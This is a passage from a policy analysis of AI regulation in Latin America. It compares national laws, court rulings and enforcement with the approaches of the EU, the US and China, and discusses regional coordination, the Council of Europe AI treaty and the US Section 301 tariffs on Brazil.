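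A general AI law would mostly add duties that apply before harm occurs. Currently, no Colombian authority has clear power to make an employer test its recruitment software for bias before using it, except to the extent that data protection law requires it.

### Why Argentina and Mexico have no general AI law

In Argentina, the main obstacle to AI legislation is political. Members of Congress from several parties have filed AI bills, but President Javier Milei's government presents light regulation as a reason to invest in the country. Argentine bills lapse after about two years if neither house passes them, so a government that opposes a bill can often wait for it to expire.

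Argentina has had a rule that fits AI well since 2000. Article 20 of its data protection law forbids courts and public authorities to judge a person's conduct solely on the basis of a computer-generated profile, and any decision that breaks the rule is void. If a province cut off a woman's benefit only because a program had labelled her a likely cheat, she could have the decision annulled. The rule does not cover private companies, and the word "solely" weakens it, as in Brazil, because officials can try to avoid it by adding a signature. The national agency for access to public information enforces the data protection law. In 2023 the cabinet chief's office issued recommendations on trustworthy AI for the public sector, but they do not bind anyone as a statute does.

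Mexico's formal reason for not having a general AI law is constitutional. The federal Congress may legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it, and AI is not expressly one of them. Legislators have proposed adding AI to the list in Article 73. Without that change, a general AI law would invite the objection that the states should regulate AI.

This constitutional obstacle is fairly small. Mexico's governing party, Morena, and its allies have had the votes to amend the Constitution since 2024, and they used them to abolish the data regulator, INAI. They could also have amended Article 73 to let Congress legislate on AI if it had been a priority. Even without an amendment, Congress could regulate much of AI through its existing powers over commerce, labour and personal data.

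In the meantime, Mexico has scattered provisions. The 2025 data protection law lets people object to some automated decisions. A 2021 reform of the federal criminal code, part of the reforms that Mexicans call the Olimpia Law, punishes people who share intimate images without consent, and one article extends the crime to images that do not show the person they are said to show. Legislators wrote that article before image generators were common, but it describes a deepfake nude fairly well. The article applies to the person who shares the image. The maker of the app that produced it would need to have taken part in the crime somehow, which is much harder to prove.

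### The region in one table

Smaller states are also drafting AI laws. In Costa Rica, a legislative committee approved a new text for an AI bill on 23 October 2025 (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, *Ley para la implementación de sistemas de inteligencia artificial (IA)*, 2025). Committee approval is an early stage, and a new legislature took over in May 2026.

| Country | Instrument | Stage | Who enforces | Sanctions |
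|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law 31814 (2023) and 2025 regulation | In force, with deadlines to 2029 | SGTD, which refers cases | None of its own; other agencies use theirs |
| El Salvador | AI promotion law (2025) | In force | ANIA | Orders and referrals; loss of safeguards |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 | Before the Chamber of Deputies | Sector regulators, with the ANPD | Up to R$50 million or 2% of turnover; suspension |
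| Chile | AI bill (2024) | Passed by the deputies, sent to the Senate | Data protection agency | Up to 20,000 monthly tax units, as filed |
| Chile | Law 21.719 on personal data | Delayed to 15 October 2027 | The same agency, not yet operating | Up to 20,000 monthly tax units; 4% of revenue for some repeat offenders |
| Colombia | Government AI bills (2025) | Not law | SIC, under the 2012 data protection law | Fines and closure |
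| Argentina | Data protection law (2000) | In force; no general AI law | Information access agency; courts | Fines; void decisions |
| Mexico | Data protection and criminal laws | In force; no general AI law | Anti-Corruption Ministry; prosecutors | Fines; prison |
| Costa Rica | Bill 24.484 | Committee text of October 2025 | None yet | None yet |

### Have the AI laws produced any enforcement?

Neither Peru's law nor El Salvador's is known to have led to a sanction. Some enforcement may not be public, though, because both authorities are designed to start by sending guidance or referring cases, which an agency can do without announcing it.

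It is also too early to blame the agencies for not having published lists of violators by December 2026. Peru's first deadline for companies and ministries passed only that September, and El Salvador's one-year period for registering systems already in operation ended the same month.

The number may not change much with time alone, though. A Peruvian bank or a Salvadoran insurer that ignores its AI duties will at first receive a letter, and any fine must come from another body under another statute. The region's penalties so far have also come under other statutes. Colombia used its 2012 data protection law against World, and Brazil's ANPD has relied on the LGPD.

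The first test of Peru's rules will probably involve a public body, because the Comptroller General can pursue officials and impact assessments are compulsory for public bodies. A journalist could start it by requesting a ministry's assessment of a system it introduced after the deadline. El Salvador's law may first be tested in a private lawsuit, when a developer claims protection under Article 19 and a judge must decide what counts as a reasonable effort.

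## Is there a Latin American model distinct from those of the EU, the US and China?

A distinct Latin American model would need features that most countries in the region share, that the EU, the US and China lack, and that change what companies and governments do. Peru and El Salvador have the region's only general AI laws, and neither law is known to have led to a sanction, so a distinct model would have to rest mostly on courts, data regulators and older statutes.

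### The EU, the US and China in late 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a single law for the whole bloc. It bans some uses, sets duties for high-risk systems, requires labels on AI-made content and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began to enforce it on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies must now label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Except for small companies, the maximum fine for a banned use is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

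An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's heaviest duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that works as a safety component in regulated products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisors.

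*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that companies now have to give less information in a public database when they decide that a listed system is not high-risk. The Senate's version of Brazil's Bill 2338 would require even less, since a company would not have to record the decision at all.

The EU also has rules that apply after harm occurs. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing a directive that makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault.

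The US has no general federal AI law. California requires the developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Much of the remaining accountability comes through lawsuits. The mother of a 14-year-old who died after using a chatbot compulsively sued its maker, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

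The US federal government has mostly tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft law that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

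*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms upset plans to override state laws. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) says strong federal legislation is now much more likely, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to prepare for congressional inquiries and check their exposure in states with new attorneys general. Juries and state officials will probably remain the main source of accountability in 2027.

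China regulates the company that offers a service to the public. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launch. Rules from 2023 make the company responsible for what the service generates, as if it had produced the content. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI content, visibly and in the file's metadata. The regulator's concerns include political content, so a company answers far more to the state than to the people its system affects. Chinese courts do hear private claims, though, and in 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service provider liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero.

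### Who answers to whom?

The Latin American column describes what is in force, not what Brazil's or Chile's bills would add.

| | EU | US | China | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer? | Developers first, then deployers | Whoever a plaintiff or state attorney general pursues | The company that offers the service | Mostly platforms, deployers and public bodies |
| To whom? | National authorities; the AI Office for general-purpose models | Courts, juries, state attorneys general | The Cyberspace Administration | Judges, data regulators and, in Brazil, electoral courts |
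| For what? | Banned uses and missing labels; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Injury, deception, breaches of state law | Unfiled services, missing labels, forbidden content | Violated rights, missing consent, unlawful content |
| With what consequence? | Large fines; removal from the market | Damages, settlements, civil penalties | Correction orders and suspension | Orders to stop, damages and mostly small fines |
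| Before or after harm? | Mostly before | Mostly after | Before launch and afterwards | Mostly after |
| The most capable general-purpose models | Tests, security and incident reports above a threshold of computing power | Safety plans and incident reports in California | The same filing as other public services | No specific duties |

Latin America resembles the US more than the EU in timing. But a Colombian who files a tutela can get a court order quickly and without a lawyer, while an American plaintiff typically wants money and usually needs a lawyer who expects the case to win money.

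The largest gap in Latin American AI regulation concerns the most capable models. Only pending bills address them, chiefly Brazil's Bill 2338, which would impose duties on models that pose systemic risk. The political scientist Julia Pomares thinks this gap matters less than it might seem. In *AI Governance in Latin America*, Pomares (2025) argues that the region should concentrate on adopting AI and building applications, because it has little part in creating foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Brazil announced US$4 billion for four years of AI policy and Colombia US$110 million for five, while the private Stargate venture in the US plans to spend up to US$500 billion by 2029.

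Pomares is right that a Brazilian rule for training frontier models would apply to almost nobody in Brazil. Even without such a rule, Brazilians who use those models benefit when a developer tests one to comply with EU or California law, since it is usually the same model everywhere. But a developer could meet its European duties without checking whether its safeguards work as well in Portuguese or Guaraní as in English, or how its chatbot handles a Peruvian election.

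### Does the region copy Brussels?

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because companies apply them everywhere or because other states copy them. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Jose Luis Ambrosy thinks Latin America is copying them, and describes the regional agenda as a "horizontal, risk-based framework inspired by Europe" that focuses on fundamental rights. Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* is more cautious. It identifies the AI Act's risk levels in most of the region's bills and says a Brussels effect "may be taking place".

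The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America* finds that the region's AI bills share a broad scope, a strong focus on fundamental rights and a preference for rules that apply before harm occurs, but differ in their institutions and in the specific duties they place on companies.

Chilean bills have followed the EU's AI Act only loosely. A 2023 bill by members of Chile's Congress cited the Act in its preamble but required prior authorisation for every AI system, which the EU has never done. The government's 2024 bill kept the Act's risk levels but relied more on self-regulation and checks after launch. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026), in *The Rise of AI Authorities?*, call the general pattern selective adaptation and offer a good explanation for it. Countries have a reason to copy EU data protection law, because personal data can flow freely from the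 EU to any country whose law the Commission finds adequate, as it did with Argentina in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012. Copying the AI Act brings no comparable benefit, so legislators can take the parts they like.

Rules that Latin American countries borrow from the EU can take effect before the EU's own. A bank in Lima has had to warn loan applicants about its scoring model since September 2026, while a bank in Madrid has until December 2027 to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. Peru's lead is a little smaller than these dates suggest, because the Peruvian bank faces no clear fine if it doesn't give the warning.

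The postponement also complicates a common argument against copying the AI Act. The IAPP warns in *AI regulation in Latin America* that the EU's framework depends on institutional capacity that the region may lack. Pomares agrees, as do Saverino and colleagues, and Chile's missing data protection agency supports their concern. But the EU has delayed its own rules for much the same reason, which suggests that the AI Act is hard to implement anywhere.

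The best evidence against the copying view, which looks only at bills, comes from Brazil's courts and regulators. The Supreme Court rewrote platform liability, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) wrote rules on deepfakes, and the data protection authority (ANPD) stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilian users' data. They did this without an AI statute and before the EU began enforcing most of its AI Act.

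European law can also influence Latin America through its judges. Since 2000, a hosting service in the EU has risked liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. Brazil's Supreme Court moved closer to this approach when it replaced the court-order rule with notice and removal for most content. In 2020, it had also drawn on a German census judgment when it protected phone customers' data. The Court's presumption that platforms are at fault for paid adverts owes less to European law, which has generally based a platform's liability for an advert on what the platform knew.

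There is less sign that companies simply apply EU rules worldwide. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) considered both this route and governments copying EU rules, which they thought less likely in China because it has its own. The company route depends partly on firms not being able to easily offer different versions in different markets. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil alone in 2024, so firms can evidently vary features by country.

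### Two bans on AI-made nudes

Brazil and the EU both banned AI-made intimate images in 2026, responding to the same problem after the Grok scandal. EU negotiators agreed on their ban on 7 May, and President Lula signed Decree 12.976 on 20 May. Brazil's ban applied first, from 20 July, while the EU's applied from 2 December. The timing does not suggest that Brazil simply copied the EU. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU ban, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law on deepfakes.

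The two texts differ a good deal, starting with what counts as intimate. Brazil's decree, as published in the Diário Oficial da União, defines it to include partial nudity and any "sexualising context", so it probably covers the bikini pictures that Grok made. The EU definition covers realistic images of specific exposed body parts or of sexually explicit activity, and the preamble expressly excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal those parts. Many of the pictures that started the scandal would therefore fall outside the EU's ban, although data protection law and national criminal law may still apply.

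The EU and Brazil treat consent differently. If a photographer uses an online AI tool to alter a nude portrait with the subject's explicit consent, the EU's ban does not apply. Brazil's Article 9 forbids services from generating or modifying another person's intimate content and contains no exception for consent. A court could infer one from the article's reference to a "victim", but a cautious service would refuse the request.

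The EU's ban is more precise about fault. Under the enacted text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer breaks the ban by selling a system made for this purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A single picture that gets past a good filter does not break the EU ban, but it might break Brazil's rules on a literal reading of Article 9. The next article, however, scales the required safeguards to a service's traffic and risk.

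The EU's ban also covers developers who release a model for download, while Brazil's covers only online services. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* describes a gap in EU platform law, which could already deal with Grok because it runs inside X, but not with separate apps.

Brazil does more for the victim than the EU or the US. Decree 12.976 requires platforms to remove an image within two hours of a notice. The US Take It Down Act, a federal law of 2025, allows them 48 hours, and the EU's AI Act gives victims no equivalent right. *Brazil moves to increase citizens security online*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues for speed because people make more copies the longer an image stays up.

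The EU's penalty is heavier. Brazil's decree sets no fine of its own, and the LGPD's ceiling of R$50 million per infraction is well under a third of the EU's €35 million. By acting through a decree, Brazil gained four and a half months but accepted a weaker legal basis, which was probably worthwhile for the women affected in the meantime.

Neither ban is known to have led to a fine. But Digital Policy Alert's *National Secretariat for Digital Rights issued report on AI tools* records that Brazil's Justice Ministry examined 32 websites that make nude images from photographs and referred its findings to other authorities on 15 July. The ANPD's check of the app stores followed in August.

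### Is there a rights-based model led by courts?

Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) argues that the region's "strong tradition of social rights-based regulation" is a good foundation for governing AI. Cortez and Pilati defend the Brazilian Supreme Court's platform ruling on constitutional grounds. Together, these arguments suggest a model in which people enforce constitutional rights against AI in court, without waiting for an AI law.

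Much of that is true across the region, where amparo, tutela and similar actions are widely available. Court orders like the one that kept Buenos Aires's facial recognition system switched off have so far had more effect than any AI statute there.

El Salvador fits the court-led model poorly. Its AI law protects developers from some liability, and its courts are unlikely to make up for that. In May 2021 the legislature removed all the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, which hears amparo claims, and replaced them the same day. A person can still file an amparo against a government algorithm, but the model depends on courts that are independent enough to rule against the government.

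Argentina is a harder case for both sides of this debate. Its national government wants light regulation, which doesn't look rights-based. Yet its courts have issued one of the region's strongest rulings on AI, and its data protection law has restricted decisions based on computer profiles since 2000. People still have these rights without any support from national policy, but the rights apply only within each court's jurisdiction.

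The model is also less distinctive than it sounds. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. That ruling narrows a gap that also exists in Brazil, where Article 20 of the LGPD covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On this point, European judges have done more for loan applicants than Brazilian judges have.

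Courts and judicial bodies that write general rules on AI are hard to find outside Latin America. In Brazil, the Supreme Court has written them for platforms, the TSE for election campaigns and the CNJ for the courts' own tools. Colombia's Constitutional Court has written rules for judges who use AI and required other bodies to write standards for the state's algorithms. Under the TSE's rules, a politician can lose office over a deepfake, so Saverino and colleagues' description of Brazil's approach as favouring soft law over binding rules may fit its AI strategies but does not fit its election rules.

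In Brazil, the executive then took up these rules. TozziniFreire's *New Decrees on the Liability of Digital Platforms in Brazil* (2026) explains that the 2026 decrees followed the Supreme Court's ruling. The court set the standard, the president added the procedure and the ANPD enforces the rules, while Congress has yet to legislate. No arrangement in the EU, the US or China is quite like this.

Brazil and Colombia have about 40% of Latin America's population, so this practice is significant, but it is not regional. Chile's Supreme Court ordered one man's recordings deleted and left the remaining issues to other agencies. Mexico's Supreme Court declined to create an exception that the country's copyright statute lacked.

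### Or only separate national choices?

Pomares finds AI policy in Latin America too fragmented for regional patterns to be easy to identify. Among the eight countries she studied, some are pursuing general AI laws and others have barely begun. In Argentina, she and her colleagues found no clear agreement among legislators even on whether to pass a general law or deal separately with problems such as deepfakes. She attributes much of the unevenness to voters repeatedly voting out incumbents and to polarised congresses divided among many parties.

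Events since her article have mostly supported her, although Chile's AI bill, which she thought could become law by the end of 2025, is still in the Senate. El Salvador has adopted a law that protects developers, Mexico has abolished its independent data regulator, and Brazil has kept adding duties. These countries disagree about whether to restrain AI companies at all, which is a bigger difference than any between two risk-based bills.

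Her view is right about statutes but somewhat too pessimistic about remedies. In most of these countries, a person harmed by an AI system can invoke a constitutional right, ask a judge for a fast order and complain to officials who enforce data protection law. These remedies existed before anyone wrote an AI bill. They are not exclusively Latin American, since Spain and Germany also offer fast or direct constitutional claims.

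The evidence therefore suggests that Latin America has no single AI model. Its countries have common remedies and several borrowed bills, and courts in Brazil and, to a lesser extent, Colombia have an unusual practice of writing rules. This conclusion could change only if courts in more countries did the same, for example if Argentina's or Mexico's supreme court adopted general standards for automated decisions.

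### What it costs to rely on judges

Court-led accountability produces uneven protection, since the Buenos Aires ruling covers only the city's cameras and Emotiv had to delete only one customer's data. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a company will owe the same duties to people in Lisbon and Warsaw, at least in law.

Litigation is also slow for the person who sues. Brazil's Supreme Court accepted the insulted teacher's case as a leading case in 2012 and decided it in 2025, more than a decade after Orkut closed. Legislatures are not obviously faster, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and its main duties will start more than six years later. But a late statute still protects everyone from then on, while a late ruling may protect nobody if the technology has changed.

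Judges also consider only the harms that somebody brings to them. Claimants in the region's best-known cases include organised groups such as Idec and ODIA, a former senator and a national newspaper. Their complaints concerned things people can see or already know about, such as a camera, a headset or a copied article. A job applicant ranked 400th out of 500 by a model usually doesn't know that a model was involved, so she has no reason to sue. This is the strongest argument for passing Bill 2338 or a similar law, because an impact assessment does not depend on a victim noticing the harm.

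Even an informed claimant may settle, as Folha did with OpenAI. US litigation has the same weakness, but its larger damages attract lawyers who will take the next case.

The political consequences have been most serious in Brazil. In August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court blocked X nationwide after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative there. The block lasted more than five weeks, during a municipal election campaign. In July 2025 the US government accused Moraes of censorship and imposed financial sanctions on him, which it lifted that December. A regulator enforcing a statute might have angered Washington just as much, but it could have defended its decision by pointing out that Brazil's Congress had passed the law.

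Alimonti describes how Brazil's Congress struggled to pass platform rules through a proper legislative process while large technology companies aligned themselves with the far right. This gave the Court reasons to act, but many Brazilians now see its rulings as a victory for one side. New justices can also narrow earlier rulings, as Mexico's newly elected Supreme Court may do.

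## What does the region's approach mean for global coordination?

Latin America has no single model of AI accountability to offer other regions, so its influence on global rules depends on ordinary diplomacy. Its governments can adopt common rules with other countries, accept each other's checks on companies (mutual recognition), or bargain as a group with large firms and stronger states. They have signed many texts about AI, but few are binding. Brazil has done the most bargaining, and since July 2026 its exporters have faced US tariffs imposed partly in response to its courts' orders to social networks.

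### One signature on the AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention, the first binding treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks, and provide a remedy to people whose rights it violates. Countries outside Europe can also join. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, but not Brazil, among the countries that helped draft the text.

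Uruguay signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on 2 September 2025, and the Council announced that day that it was the first Latin American country to do so. No other Latin American country has followed. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. The treaty is not yet binding because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member.

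The treaty's rules on companies are also loose. States must apply the treaty to their own authorities, but for private firms they can take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles to companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The treaty has no court to settle which measures are appropriate.

Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay all belong to the Council of Europe's older data protection convention, so distrust of European treaties doesn't explain the missing signatures on its AI treaty. Argentina hasn't signed because its current government wants less regulation. Joining would be awkward for Mexico, because the treaty requires oversight bodies that act independently, and Mexico abolished its independent data regulator three months after the treaty opened for signature.

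### Regional declarations and a court that could do more

Ministers and officials from across Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago in October 2023, at a summit that Chile organised with UNESCO and the development bank CAF. Their declaration supported ethical AI along the lines of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and began work on a regional council. A second meeting, in Montevideo a year later, adopted a roadmap. Neither text creates duties that a person could enforce, and a government could shield developers from liability, as El Salvador did, or let an AI bill lapse without breaking either one. Both still have some value because they put the officials who draft national rules in regular contact.

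The Latin American Parliament, whose members come from national congresses, writes model laws that those congresses do not have to adopt. It adopted one on neurorights in 2023, but Chile's neurorights bill has remained pending. A full model law on AI would probably fare no better, since the region's governments disagree about whether to restrain AI companies at all. A shorter one limited to common definitions and a standard form for impact assessments could still be useful. Peru lists credit scoring as high-risk but the Brazilian Senate's text of Bill 2338 does not, so a lender that works in both countries has to do a separate analysis for each.

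The Inter-American Court of Human Rights is the one regional body that could make common rules binding. It hears cases against the twenty or so states that accept its jurisdiction, including Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile and Peru. Since a 2006 case against Chile, it has held that national judges must take its interpretation of the American Convention on Human Rights into account when they apply domestic law. In an October 2023 ruling on Colombian intelligence agencies that had spied on a lawyers' collective, the Court recognised a right to informational self-determination, which gives people some control over the data a state holds about them. Someone whose face a police force had secretly added to a watch list could cite that ruling, although the case was not about AI.

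The Court can also write general standards without waiting for a victim to bring a case. Chile and Colombia asked it in January 2023 what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency, and it answered in July 2025. Any member state of the Organization of American States could ask the same question about automated decisions.

AI changes a lot in two and a half years, though a principle such as the right to an explanation goes out of date more slowly than a technical rule. A bigger limit is that the Court judges states, not companies, and the United States has never accepted its jurisdiction. The Court could require Peru to supervise a chatbot properly, but it would have no power over the California company that makes the chatbot.

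### Data moves freely between Brazil and the EU

Mutual recognition has gone furthest in data protection. In January 2026 the European Commission and Brazil each recognised the other's data protection as adequate, so companies can send personal data in both directions without special contract clauses. The Commission had already recognised Argentina's and Uruguay's data protection as adequate.

Suppose a hospital group in Lisbon wants a São Paulo firm to develop a model that reads chest X-rays. Under the adequacy decision, the group can now send the scans to Brazil about as easily as to Spain. But the firm still needs a legal ground to train on them, and the decision doesn't show that the model works. It also helps little with the largest models, because their developers mostly run them on servers in the United States, and sending data from Brazil to those servers still requires another legal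 basis.

The EU's adequacy decision for Brazil may have its most lasting effect on the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. EU law requires the Commission to review adequacy decisions at least every four years and lets it withdraw them, so a government that weakened the ANPD would risk losing an advantage for Brazilian exporters of digital services. No international text on AI gives the agency comparable protection.

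Latin American countries don't officially recognize each other's checks on AI systems, so an impact assessment that satisfies Peru's rules would have no official standing in Brazil. Neither would a European conformity assessment. Regulators also repeat each other's work, as Brazil's and Colombia's did when they investigated World's iris scans separately. The Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which links the region's data authorities with those of Spain and Portugal, could reduce this duplication. In May 2023 it announced a coordinated action on ChatGPT. Sharing test results would take less work than writing a treaty. If Brazil's ANPD gave the photographs and prompts from its Grok tests to its counterparts in Bogotá and Montevideo, they could repeat the tests in an afternoon.

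### Brazil in the G20, BRICS and the UN

Brazil has promoted AI governance through the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India. As G20 president in 2024, it got leaders to endorse transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI in general terms. In July 2025 it hosted the BRICS summit, where leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance. They called for the UN to have a central role, defended each country's right to regulate AI within its borders, and asked for fairer access to the technology and fair pay for rights holders. The request for fair pay resembles the copyright section that Brazil's Congress may delete from Bill 2338.

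BRICS is poorly suited to presenting a regional position because Brazil is its only full member from Latin America. Argentina turned down an invitation to join at the end of 2023. The group's members also want different things from AI rules, and governments can invoke each state's right to regulate both to censor chatbots and to protect their users.

Smaller countries from the region have done more to shape AI governance at the UN than people tend to notice. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that produced an international scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia became the dialogue's co-chairs. But in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to two, Paraguay and the United States voted against.

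The General Assembly gave the panel and the dialogue modest powers. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and it may not cover military AI. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and asked its co-chairs for a summary, not a negotiated agreement. Together, the two are still probably the best forum for countries that build no frontier models, since the panel can at least give a ministry in Asunción or Quito the same evidence that one in London has.

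China offered another forum in July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Cheap open models and training for engineers would appeal to much of Latin America, but joining would have serious diplomatic drawbacks for Brazil. *Governo avalia que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs* (Pordeus León, 2026) reports that Brazil's government believes Washington is using tariffs partly to get a deal on critical minerals that would help the United States compete with China. Taking a prominent role in a Chinese organisation would weaken Brazil's position in those talks, and Brazil can use Chinese open models without joining.

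Brazil has had more influence where it can block a decision. The World Trade Organization (WTO) decides by consensus, and since 1998 its members have agreed, for a few years at a time, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. Covington's *Results of US Section 301 Investigation into Brazil* (2026) describes Brazil's leading role in opposing the US push to extend that agreement for several more years at a ministerial conference in March 2026. If the agreement lapsed, a country could try to tax digital services from abroad, perhaps including AI. This gives Brazil leverage in negotiations, though it has no obvious connection to accountability for harm.

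### What the US tariffs were about

Section 301 of the US Trade Act lets the government retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil on 15 July 2025, on President Trump's instructions. The digital complaints in USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) covered the Supreme Court's ruling on platform liability, secret court orders to remove posts and accounts, limits on sending personal data abroad, and Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. They did not include Bill 2338. The investigation also covered ethanol, deforestation, corruption, intellectual property and Brazil's trade deals with India and Mexico.

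USTR had narrowed its digital complaints against Brazil by the time it reached its findings on 1 June 2026. It objected to the secret orders and to Pix but made no findings "at this time" on the platform ruling or data transfers, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026). The last two matter most for AI because they concern liability for deepfakes and where companies can train on Brazilians' data. Washington did not punish Brazil for either, but it kept the option of returning to them.

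In its reply, *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), the Government of Brazil argued that its rules apply equally to domestic and foreign companies and that the most visible platforms merely happen to be American. It said judges had ordered X to block accounts because people were using them to threaten police officers and publish their personal data. The equal-treatment argument is strong, since USTR named no rule that treats foreign platforms differently. Sealed orders are harder to defend. Brazil says secrecy protects privacy and investigations, and that the parties keep their rights, but outsiders cannot tell whether a sealed order was justified.

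On 15 July, after two hearings and more than 360 written comments, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The tariff took effect on 22 July on top of an existing 10% tariff, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *USTR Announces Final Section 301 Tariff Action on Brazil* (2026). Covington notes that the June proposal had exempted over 1,600 product categories, including petroleum, coffee, beef, orange juice and civil aircraft. Even so, Silva (2026) reported in *Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win* that duties of 25% and 37.5% covered US$10.8 billion of exports by late October.

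### Did the tariffs change Brazil's rules?

| When | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Opens the investigation | Supreme Court had just narrowed the platforms' liability shield |
| May and June 2026 | Announces findings and proposes a 25% tariff | Lula signs two decrees on platforms; the Court makes its ruling final |
| July 2026 | Tariff takes effect on 22 July | Decrees take effect on 20 July |
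| November and December 2026 | Proposes new duties on aircraft and sugar | Chamber of Deputies passes the digital markets bill |

Brazil kept adding digital rules throughout the trade dispute. Its Supreme Court softened some of the platforms' duties in June 2026, but no public evidence links those changes to the dispute.

The digital markets bill covers competition, not AI, but it is the best test of American pressure because American politicians attacked it by name. ISTOÉ's *EUA criticam lei digital brasileira* (2026) reports that in July 2026 twenty Republican members of the House of Representatives asked USTR to act against the bill as discriminatory. Sputnik Brasil's *Tarifaço dos EUA pressiona PL das big techs* (2026) claimed that Lula's government still supported the bill but avoided speeding it up, to prevent another conflict with American companies. This evidence is weak because Sputnik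 is a Russian state outlet and was repeating an unnamed Brazilian news site. The same report also gave the election calendar as a reason for delay. If there was a pause, it ended quickly, since the Chamber passed the bill days after Washington proposed the new duties. The Senate still has to vote on it.

The new US tariffs are still only a proposal. Pordeus León describes a 10% duty on finished aircraft and sugar, while The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) gives the sugar duty as a fixed US$0.44 to US$0.60 per kilogram above the import quota, with comments open until 30 December. Brazil's government said it would not give in and believes the tariffs are partly meant to discourage regulation of large technology companies.

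Giving in would also be unusually damaging at home. In June the Supreme Court sentenced Eduardo Bolsonaro, a son of the former president, to four years and two months in prison, finding that he had sought US sanctions to coerce the Court. A government that dropped a digital rule under pressure would seem to reward him. Brazil can also withstand the tariffs, as its total exports still grew by 13.3% between January and November 2026.

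Smaller or friendlier governments have conceded more. In a joint statement on trade with Washington in November 2025, Argentina committed to recognising the United States as an adequate destination for personal data. American companies would welcome that, but it could complicate Argentina's own adequacy status with the EU, which considers where European data is sent next. US pressure, or at least the offer of a trade deal, seems to have changed a rule that affects AI companies, without a tariff aimed at Argentina's digital laws. Looking only at Brazil would therefore make Latin American regulators seem more secure against outside pressure than they are.

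### When a company changes a product for one country

A Latin American regulator would have global influence if companies kept the changes it won and applied them elsewhere. There is little sign of this in the known cases.

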